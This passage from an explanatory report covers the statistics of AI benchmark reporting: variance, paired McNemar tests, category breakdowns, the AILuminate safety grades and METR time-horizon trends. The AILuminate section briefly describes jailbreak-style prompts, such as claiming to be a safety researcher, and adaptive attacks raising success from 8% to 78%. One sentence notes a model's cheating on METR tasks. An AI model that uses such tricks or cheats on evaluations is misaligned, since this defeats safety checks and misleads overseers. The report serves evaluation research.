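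Some evaluators try to remove the inconsistency by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, but Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false test, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it considers more likely, so a 60% chance of being right becomes a certainty and a 40% chance becomes zero. In the worked example, V_between would triple to 1/4. The total variance for a single run would be no lower than before, and further runs could no longer reduce it. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical output in practice, partly because of how providers batch requests.

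Two benchmarks with the same average can therefore need different changes to make their scores more precise. *New Report*, a research summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two question sets from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set asks about simple tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would gain more from adding new questions on the table set and more from repeating attempts on the logic set.

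### The items on the test and the wider task

A score can describe how well a model does on the benchmark's items, or how well it would do on all the similar items that could have been written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's summary, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The best estimate of each is often close to the plain average, but the two estimates differ in their uncertainty.

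For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the model answering the same item differently on different attempts. In Miller's example with ten attempts at each of 500 items, the standard error is about 0.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.4 for generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the test even when there is only weak evidence that it is better at the wider task.

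The usual formula estimates the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. Readers can apply it to a published total if they can assume that the items are independent and scored 0 or 1. The formula overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. To correct this, an evaluator needs several scores for each item, because no one can tell from a total how much of p(1 − p) comes from the model's inconsistency.

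Keller and colleagues also propose getting more out of item scores with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that an AI system's chance p of solving an item depends on the system's ability and the item's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

This method resembles METR's curve for time horizons, but it estimates difficulty from the scores of many AI systems rather than from human working time. The researchers applied it to 22 systems on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. According to NIST, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the usual averages but had narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across items. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals could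 be misleading, though the method offers some ways to check the assumptions.

It also estimates how hard each item was. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially difficult for the 22 systems. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Perhaps people and AI systems struggle with different questions, or perhaps the labels are wrong even for people. The estimates aren't enough to determine which, but researchers can use them to choose questions to examine.

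A test can have both kinds of accuracy without measuring the ability it is named after. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose makers copied the questions from a popular tutorial site. If the best-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site, the scores may be stable and the intervals narrow, but the scores measure memorisation. Adding more items from the same site would make the scores more precise, but they would still measure memorisation.

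### Why comparing two models takes item-level data

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 420, so the scores are 80% and 84%. A reader who treats them as results from two separate samples can combine the standard errors, 1.79 and 1.64 points, into a standard error for the difference:

√(1.79² + 1.64²) = 2.43 points

B's lead of 4 points is 1.65 standard errors, which is too small to be called statistically significant. By convention, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

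But both models answered the same 500 items. If the test happened to include unusually easy questions, both scores were probably higher as a result, and much of that increase cancels out in the difference between them. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' scores on each item. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, explains that pairing makes a test more powerful because it controls for item difficulty.

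When every score is 0 or 1, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. It uses two counts: b, the number of items that only B solved, and c, the number that only A solved. Items that both models solved, or that both missed, tell us nothing about which is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test statistic is:

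z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

B solved 20 more items than A, so b − c is 20 and the statistic is 20/√(b + c). The totals don't determine b + c. B missed 80 items, so c, the number of items only A solved, could be anything from 0 to 80. The table shows the two extremes and two cases between them.

| Only B solved (b) | Only A solved (c) | Both solved | Neither solved | Correlation between scores | McNemar statistic | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
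|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 400 | 80 | 0.87 | 4.47 | about 0.00001 |
| 50 | 30 | 370 | 50 | 0.46 | 2.24 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 60 | 340 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 80 | 320 | 0 | −0.22 | 1.49 | 0.14 |

All four cases produce the same published scores. B's lead is statistically significant when B alone solved 50 items and A alone solved 30, but not when those counts are 80 and 60. If c, the number of items A alone solved, is above 42, the lead is no longer significant and could easily be noise.

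Researchers use slightly different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, which makes a significant result slightly less likely. When b + c is small, an exact calculation is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with 20 invented cases, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes. Nine coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to one about 4% of the time, whereas the formula above would give 2%.

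Miller's version of the paired comparison also works for scores with partial credit. It adjusts the standard error of the difference for the correlation between the two models' item scores:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

In the case with 50 and 30, the correlation of 0.46 reduces the standard error from 2.43 to 1.78 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. A publisher could therefore make the comparison possible by adding one number for each pair of models, as Miller encourages authors to do.

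His fictional example shows how the adjustments work together. A model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon by about 3 points on each of two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third. After pairing and clustering, only Galleon's win is statistically significant, although most readers would pick Dreadnought from the scores alone. Galleon's win comes from 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's comes from only 164 and the other from MGSM, where the questions come in groups.

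### How often leaderboard gaps are too small

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied paired tests to two public leaderboards. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models did not meet the paper's standard. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten did not meet it. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups of related questions.

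Kotawala asks whether a benchmark is large enough to detect a real gap of the observed size at least 80% of the time, which requires a statistic of about 2.80, not 1.96. A lead can be significant and still fail this standard, as B's would in the case with 50 and 30, so the figures above don't mean that 11 of the 40 leads were noise. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B and gemma-7B were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag. The probability of such a gap by chance was 4.9% by the usual version of McNemar's test and 5.4% by the exact version, so the gap was significant only by the usual version. HellaSwag had about half the items it needed to meet Kotawala's standard for this gap.

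Leaderboard readers also often compare many models at once. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still look significantly different at the 5% level. Stricter thresholds can correct for this, but then the benchmark needs even more items to detect a real difference.

Kotawala found that an unpaired comparison typically needs 2.15 times as many items as a paired one to detect the same gap. The paper attributes the unpaired method to Miller, which is a little unfair, since Miller calls that method naive and bases his own sample-size formula on pairing. With that formula, he calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The 970 figure depends on invented but plausible values for how much scores vary and how closely the two models agree.

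NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance that builds on the draft. The Network asks evaluators to report a standard error or interval, run several trials per item, and calculate in advance how many items they need. It calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and tells evaluators to keep full logs, though keeping logs doesn't make them public.

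### What readers can work out from totals

If each item scores 0 or 1 and the total is the item average, readers can recover the number of correct answers, though only approximately if the average is rounded. For example, a score rounded to 72% on 500 items could mean anywhere from 358 to 362 correct answers. Readers can then use the count to calculate a rough interval for the score, subject to the assumptions about independence.

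Two totals are sometimes enough to tell whether a difference is significant. If A scores 400 out of 500, a B score of 426 or more is significantly better by McNemar's test, regardless of which items each got right. A lead of three items or fewer is never significant. For leads of 4 to 25 items, significance depends on the item scores, and close rivals on a leaderboard often fall in this range.

For those gaps, readers can estimate the correlation from other benchmarks. Kotawala's figure of 2.15 implies a typical correlation of a little over 0.5 between two models' item scores. If that held for A and B, the statistic would be about 2.4 and B's lead would be significant. But the lowest correlation among Kotawala's 40 pairs was about 0.25, and at that value the statistic would be only about 1.9. B is therefore probably the better model, but noise could still explain its lead.

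The reader also cannot tell which items changed. Suppose A is the current version of a company's model and B is an update. The rise from 400 to 420 could come from 20 new successes and no new failures, or from 100 new successes and 80 new failures. In the second case, a customer who relies on the model for some of those 80 tasks would notice the failures even though the published score went up.

The totals also give little information about whether the models make the same mistakes. A company that ran both models and could recognise a correct answer from either would solve at least 420 of the 500 items. It would solve exactly 420 in the first row of the table, where adding A to B would be useless, and all 500 in the last row.

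Readers also can't work out item difficulty from totals. An item that every model fails may be the hardest on the test or have a wrong answer key, but a reader who has only totals can't identify it. Researchers can find such items from the item scores, without the models' responses. The Ukrainian grammar study publishes every item score for all 19 models it tested, so anyone can rerun its comparisons on an ordinary computer without running the models again.

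## What category breakdowns show and hide

A category breakdown can reveal weaknesses that are averaged out in the total, and it can help readers check whether the total changed because the model changed or because the test did. But each category has fewer items than the whole benchmark, so its score is noisier. The category's label also may not describe what made its items easy or hard.

### The Gender Shades audit

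*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial face classifiers, including the one that Burnell and colleagues cite. The study used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, which the study combined into two groups, lighter and darker.

| Program | Overall accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, darker-skinned men | Error rate, lighter-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
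|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

"Gender Shades" tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and at least 61% of each program's errors. The abstract gives the highest error rates for two groups, 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the first is from IBM's program and the second from Face++'s. The widest gap between these groups within a single program was 34.4 percentage points, for IBM's.

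Separate breakdowns by gender and by skin type would have made the problem look smaller. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of people with darker skin, but more than a third of darker-skinned women. A reader who also knew the size of each group could have worked this out. The program made about 132 errors on darker-skinned faces but only about 39 on men, so at least 93 of the 132 must have been on the 271 darker-skinned women, an error rate of at least 34%. This works because the program made so few errors on men, and the two breakdowns would have left a much wider range if its errors had been spread more evenly.

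Poor photographs could have explained part of the gap, since the African parliaments' pictures tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, whose 437 photographs were of consistent quality and included both skin groups. Every program still did worst on darker-skinned women, and all of Microsoft's errors were on them. The researchers don't claim that skin colour itself caused the errors. Skin colour may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. The breakdown shows which group the errors fall on, but finding their cause takes further work.

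Buolamwini and Gebru believe theirs was the first gender classification benchmark with these skin type labels, so anyone who wanted the same breakdown from an existing benchmark would have had to label the faces first. They ran the tests in April and May 2017, and the error rates don't describe current products.

### When every category rises and the total falls

In IJB-A, a US government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If IBM's program kept its error rate for each group, its overall error rate on that mix would drop from 12.1% to 5.1%. A buyer might mistake the lower figure for an improvement in the program.

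A change in the mix of easy and hard items can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. Models get too good at it, so its makers release a second version with 40 easy items and 60 hard ones. A company tested its old model on the first version and its new model on the second.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Total on version 1 (80 easy, 20 hard) | Total on version 2 (40 easy, 60 hard) |
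|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 30% | 78% | 54% |
| New model | 95% | 40% | 84% | 62% |

The company publishes 78% for the old model and 62% for the new one, a fall of 16 points, although the new model is better on both kinds of item. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The old model would have scored 54% on the harder mix, so the change in mix lowered the score by 24 points and the new model's improvement raised it by only 8.

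The reversal can't happen if both models take the same items with the same weights. If w is the share of the weight on easy items, each model's total is:

total = w × (easy score) + (1 − w) × (hard score)

The new model's lead on a single version is therefore w × 5 + (1 − w) × 10 points. This is between 5 and 10 points for any w, so a total can't fall when every category rises. The totals can reverse only if w differs between the two models.

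The weights can differ even when the benchmark stays the same. Suppose a technical fault stops the new model's run on 40 of the 80 easy items in version 1, and the evaluator leaves those items out. The new model then solves 38 of 40 easy items and 8 of 20 hard ones, for a total of 76.7%, below the old model's 78%. Discarding runs with timeouts, refusals or cheating can also change the weights, so a reader needs to know how many items each model's score covers.

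Recalculating both totals on the same mix shows that the new model is ahead, assuming the hard items in the two versions are equally hard. If the 40 added hard items are easier than the original 20, the rise from 30% to 40% may come from the items rather than the model, and the category score is misleading in the same way as the total. Running the old model on version 2 avoids this problem, if the old model is still available.

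### Noise in small categories

A benchmark of 500 items with 20 equal categories has 25 items in each. If a model scores 80% in one category, the standard error is 8 points and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%, so a reader can't tell from that score whether the model is mediocre or excellent at the subject.

The South African photographs in *Gender Shades* show how easily results from a small group can mislead. They included only 27 lighter-skinned women, and IBM's program classified all of them correctly. On the full set, it misclassified 7.1% of lighter-skinned women. At that error rate, a group of 27 would contain no errors about one time in seven, so the perfect score doesn't show that the program did better in South Africa. The audit's main finding, the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, is far larger than the margin of error. IBM's program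 misclassified 34.7% of the 271 darker-skinned women in the full set, with a margin of about 6 percentage points.

A table with many categories also gives chance many opportunities to produce a striking result. Suppose a company updates its model without changing its real ability at anything, and tests all 20 categories for a difference at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows a "significant" difference is:

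1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

These false differences can be large. If the two versions' item scores have a correlation of 0.5 and both average 80%, the standard error of the difference in one category is 8 points. Across the 20 categories, the largest gain and the largest drop would each average about 15 points by chance alone. A reader could easily conclude that the update had made the model better at chemistry and worse at law.

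Burnell and colleagues, who argue for breakdowns, acknowledge this danger and advise researchers to use many varied items and correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each difference then has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires a gap of about 24 points. At that threshold, researchers would miss a real 15-point drop in one category almost nine times in ten. To detect such a drop 80% of the time, they would need roughly 100 items per category, or about 2,000 in the whole benchmark.

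Many current benchmarks are much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests whether models can interpret scientific images, using 161 tasks in eight domains, or about 20 per domain. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 64%. It answered correctly on all three attempts at 103 tasks, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also reports that Gemini leads in three of the eight domains. One task changes a domain score by about 5 percentage points, and some model has to come first in each domain even if none is really better. Among five equally good models, at least one would lead in three or more of the eight domains about 84% of the time, leaving ties aside. The domain results may still reflect real strengths, but leading in three domains is weak evidence of them.

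### Categories chosen after the results

The 64% calculation assumes that the reader can see all 20 comparisons. A publisher can also make the comparisons privately and report only the interesting one. Suppose the company with the unchanged model splits its 500 items by subject, then by length, by language and by answer format, until it finds that the update is significantly better on long questions, and then announces that improvement. Readers see one comparison that passed the 5% test and can't correct for the others because they don't know how many there were.

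This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who notices an odd result and then thinks of a good explanation for it may sincerely believe that the category was an obvious one to check. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) recommends pre-registration, in which researchers write down what they will measure and report before they run the study. It also recommends breakdowns, and points out that the conclusions depend on which groups are compared and how. The publisher should explain those choices.

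*Gender Shades* is a good example. Earlier tests had found that gender classification programs did worse on women, and other research had found racial differences in face recognition, so the researchers had reasons to build their set of photographs around gender and skin type. They merged the six skin types into two groups because a label based on a photograph could easily be off by one type. They also published the results for all six types in a supplement, so a reader who suspects that the dividing line was chosen to produce a particular result can try another one.

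Benchmark makers can also build the categories into the test. Burnell and colleagues describe a spatial reasoning benchmark whose makers systematically varied the concepts in its puzzles. The systems tested did much worse on puzzles about boundaries than on puzzles about the top or bottom of something. Because the concepts were part of the design, the researchers had less freedom to search for a category that happened to stand out.

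Looking for patterns after the fact is still useful. The cancers that the breast screening system missed were found only because somebody examined its errors. But a pattern found this way is a hypothesis, and testing it requires writing new items of the same kind and checking whether the model fails on those too. Outsiders can do this only if the publisher describes the category precisely enough for them to write more items.

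### Labels and what drives the scores

A large category chosen in advance can still mislead if its items don't test the ability it is named for. Burnell and colleagues mention an image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses. It had learned to rely on backgrounds and on watermarks identifying the picture's source. Its high score for horses accurately counted its correct answers, but would have been a poor guide to its performance on photographs without the watermark.

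Researchers can look for such problems with factor analysis, a method psychologists use to check what their tests measure. They start with a table of many models' scores on every item and look for groups of items on which the same models tend to do well or badly. Each underlying pattern is called a factor, and an item's loading on a factor measures how closely models' scores on it follow that pattern. The method doesn't use the benchmark's category labels, so researchers can compare the groups they find with the intended categories.

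Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on two benchmarks in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, using results from OpenEval, an archive they built. One was Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises, which is meant to test basic deduction. In one item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, among other facts about animals, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. The answer to every item is a mouse, a cat, a wolf or a sheep.

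Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 items into three clusters by their loadings, and the clusters matched the answer word almost perfectly. One contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" items, and the third contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. Only nine items were out of place. The answer word shouldn't matter if the items all test deduction, so the differences between models seem to depend partly on which animals each model tends to name. "Wolf" is the right answer to about a third of the items, so a model that always gave it would score about 33% without deducing anything.

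A clustering program will always produce clusters, but the researchers did not give it the answer words, so such a close match is hard to explain as a coincidence. It is strong evidence that a reader shouldn't treat a few points' difference on this task as a difference in deduction. The analysis can't rule out that some models reasoned their way to an answer, because factor analysis explains differences between models and would not detect an ability they all share equally.

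The other benchmark was MMLU-Pro. Its four main factors cut across the 14 subjects and seem to reflect kinds of reasoning:

- multi-step calculation, such as finding the voltage that an electrical transformer needs
- recall of specialised facts, such as the instruments that the US Federal Reserve uses
- explanation of concepts, such as what "hypothesis testing" means
- judgment about cases, such as why a price cut might reduce demand for a product

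The Federal Reserve and price-cut questions are both about economics, but they represent different factors. Two models that score 70% in economics might therefore have different strengths, one in recalling facts and the other in applying them. The researchers found the same spread of factors within psychology and physics.

These factors are less certain than the bAbI clusters. GPT-5 drafted their names from the 100 items most closely tied to each, and the researchers revised them by hand. As a check, they compared each model's score on those items with its scores on two other difficult tests, GPQA and Omni-MATH. The calculation factor correlated with both tests, as they had predicted, while recall and explanation correlated more weakly with either. Jiang and colleagues call the findings "descriptive rather than definitive".

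They also count the MMLU-Pro result in the benchmark's favour, since its makers wanted it to demand more reasoning than the original MMLU. Subject scores remain useful to someone who cares about the subject. A law school can read the law score to see how many law questions a model answers correctly. The score is a weaker guide to legal tasks that need a different kind of reasoning from the test questions. To find out how much weaker, researchers need many models' scores on each question, which they can't recover from a table of subject averages.

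### AILuminate's grades by hazard

Buyers may rely on the category breakdown in AILuminate, the chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, without seeing any more detailed results. MLCommons says the benchmark helps inform purchasers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, lists "Should I buy this system?" among the questions the overall grade is meant to help answer. The grades for the twelve hazards are for people who want to compare strengths and weaknesses.

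To set a grade, MLCommons divides the percentage of a system's responses that the evaluator models flag as violations by the percentage for a reference system:

relative ratio = (system's violation rate) / (reference violation rate)

A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, 0.5 to 1.5 earns Good, 1.5 to 3 earns Fair, and anything higher earns Poor. Only Excellent has an absolute standard, a violation rate of no more than 0.1%.

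The reference combines the two openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that did best on the benchmark. For each hazard, and again for the overall score, MLCommons uses the result of whichever model did worse. Suppose the reference rate is 4% for privacy and 0.5% for hate. A chatbot with violation rates of 5% and 1% would be graded Good on privacy and only Fair on hate, although it broke the privacy rules five times as often as the hate rules. Buyers can therefore use the grades to compare two products on one hazard, but not to compare one product's performance across hazards.

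The overall grade may not agree with the hazard grades. In a version with two hazards of equal size, one reference model could have a violation rate of 2% on the first hazard and 0% on the second, and the other could have the opposite. The reference rate would then be 2% for each hazard but 1% overall, so a product with 2% on both would be Good on each hazard and Fair overall. This differs from Simpson's paradox because the mix of prompts stays the same and only the standard of comparison changes.

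The wide grades make statistical sense, at least for single hazards, because each hazard has only 1,000 prompts and violations are rare. For a system with a true violation rate of 2%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. If the reference rate is also 2%, the measured ratio could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 1.43, which nearly fills the range for Good. Finer grades would mostly reflect noise. The overall grade uses 12,000 prompts, so its margin is only about 0.25 points, and the same wide range can hide real differences.

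Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator a larger source of error than the choice of prompts. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. They argue that this affects grades much less because the reference models are subject to the same bias. However, the bias only partly cancels out, because false alarms add a similar amount to both violation rates, which pulls their ratio towards 1. Suppose a product's true rate is 0.5% and the reference's is 2%, so the product deserves Very Good. If the evaluator also flags 2% of acceptable responses, the measured rates are about 2.5% and 4%, and the product gets Good. They also warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

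False alarms matter even more for the Excellent grade, which allows one violation in 1,000 responses on a single hazard. If an evaluator wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable responses, a system with no violations would usually miss the grade.

MLCommons assigns a violation to the hazard category of the prompt, whatever the response contains. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the failure counts against its defamation grade. The specialised advice category covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions. A response in this category fails if it gives advice without a suitable disclaimer, even if the advice is sound. Dangerous medical advice passes as long as it includes the disclaimer, so a Very Good grade is not evidence of medical accuracy.

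The hazard grades also average over two kinds of user. Some prompts imitate a naive person who asks for something harmful outright, and others imitate a person who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A chatbot could handle the naive requests well and fail on many of the others. MLCommons has the labels to grade the two separately, and Ghosh and colleagues list this as a possible improvement. Neither group includes expert attackers. In an exploratory study for the project, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. The grades are therefore of little use in predicting how well a product would withstand a determined expert.

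MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the English results for 15 systems. Four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Two of Mistral's models appear twice, and both rise from Fair to Good when a filter checks their output. Each grade applies to a whole product, including its filters and instructions, and a company that advertises a result must sell the system as tested. If a buyer writes new instructions for a graded model, the combination is untested. All the listed models date from 2024, so the list omits today's leading systems.

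On a given hazard, a listed product graded Fair had at least three times the flagged rate of one graded Very Good, so a company building a service for teenagers could reasonably reject a candidate with a bad grade on suicide and self-harm. Choosing between Good and Very Good calls for more caution, because two systems on either side of the line may have almost identical flagged rates. A high grade doesn't mean that a chatbot is helpful, because the score counts only violations, and a system that refused every request would have none.

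Even for self-harm, the company would want its own tests before launch, because the benchmark uses single prompts and doesn't test long conversations with someone in distress. MLCommons has also commissioned psychiatric experts from Stanford to look for unacceptable responses that ordinary annotators might miss. Until the benchmark incorporates that work, a good grade on this hazard mostly reflects what people without clinical training would notice.

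## What trend lines show and hide

A trend line can show that AI systems are getting better at something, and roughly how fast, even when the individual scores are imprecise. The best-known example is METR's chart of 50% time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 91 times as long. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. But even an increase from 6.9 to 170 minutes would be about 25-fold, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

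A trend's growth rate can also be right even if every point is wrong by the same factor. METR thinks its human working times are probably too long, because the people it timed had less background knowledge than someone who does similar work every day. If the true times were all half as long, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The error distorts the rate only if it grows or shrinks along the line, as it may when a publisher changes the items, the grader or the harness between models.

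### Which models are on the chart

METR's trend line tracks the models that were the most capable when they came out. Of the 14 models METR re-estimated in January 2026, it counted 11 as state of the art. It left out some older models because they had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. A company that uses a cheaper model therefore can't read its own progress from the line.

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff time and publishes only figures it is confident in. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. METR had also not added GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon could be from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored its cheating. If the models that are hardest to measure are also the newest and strongest, the gaps fall at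 the end of the trend line, where a change of pace would first appear.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a chart of Anthropic's progress that also includes some unreleased models. A reader who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Adding them raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier trend. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to take the extra points on trust.

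### New tasks and new software

In the same January update, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human working time of another 53. It then re-estimated models it had already measured, and some of the earlier estimates changed a lot.

| Model | Time horizon on the old suite | Time horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
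| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's estimated horizon went from 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 to 61 times, although the models were the same. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The trend line became steeper because the estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means doublings come 26% more often.

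METR considers the new suite an improvement. It published the data for both versions, so readers can see how much of the change came from the revision. A publisher that only replaced the old chart would leave readers guessing whether the models or the tasks had changed.

METR also switched harnesses, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 13 times as long as GPT-4o's with Vivaria and 27 times as long with Inspect. If METR had tested each model only once, GPT-4o with Vivaria and Sonnet 4.5 with Inspect, the chart would have shown an 18-fold difference.

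Much of that difference is probably noise. On paired tests, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. When METR ran three models on the new suite, the two harnesses gave nearly identical horizons. But METR could separate the effects of the harness and the tasks only because it still had access to those models.

### Two versions of ChatGPT

A trend can be misleading even when the items and the grader stay the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

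The researchers had published their questions and the models' responses, so others could look for the cause. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried numbers that weren't prime and concluded that, whatever the number, the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly "not prime". On a test of only primes, a model that always says "prime" scores 100% and one that always says "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from other numbers.

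Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 non-prime numbers to the test. In the revised paper, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this balanced test, about the same as the June version. The March version did much better, which suggests a real decline, but of 33 points rather than 95.

The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that would run as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the grader tried to run the marks along with the program. That could matter to a developer whose software runs the model's output directly, but it doesn't mean the model had become worse at programming. Nobody could have found either problem from the percentages alone.

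### Where the line starts

Even with the models, tasks and harness settled, the publisher has to choose when the trend line starts. METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times for three starting dates.

| Models included | Doubling time on the old suite | Doubling time on the new suite | Growth per year on the new suite | Opus 4.5's horizon, extended by one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
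| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year. The last two columns are calculated this way, and METR doesn't make these one-year forecasts. With the same data, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours grows in a year to about half a working week or to more than two working weeks, depending on the starting date.

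A longer window includes more models and depends less on any one of them, but it averages over periods when the pace may have differed. A shorter window shows a real acceleration sooner, but a couple of lucky releases can also skew it more. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which is 5- to 11-fold growth per year, but no interval for the steepest line, which covers the period since 2024. The longest line mixes results from two suites, because METR didn't re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and the first three points still come from the old one.

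People often repeat a doubling time without the period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was about seven months, and four months is close to METR's January 2026 figure for models released since 2023.

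If the pace really changed in 2024, the short window is the better guide to the next year. But choosing that window after looking at the chart is hard to defend, for the same reason that a category chosen after seeing the results is weak evidence. A publisher can avoid the problem by reporting trends for several windows, as METR does, or by releasing the data points so readers can fit their own line.

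### The longest tasks

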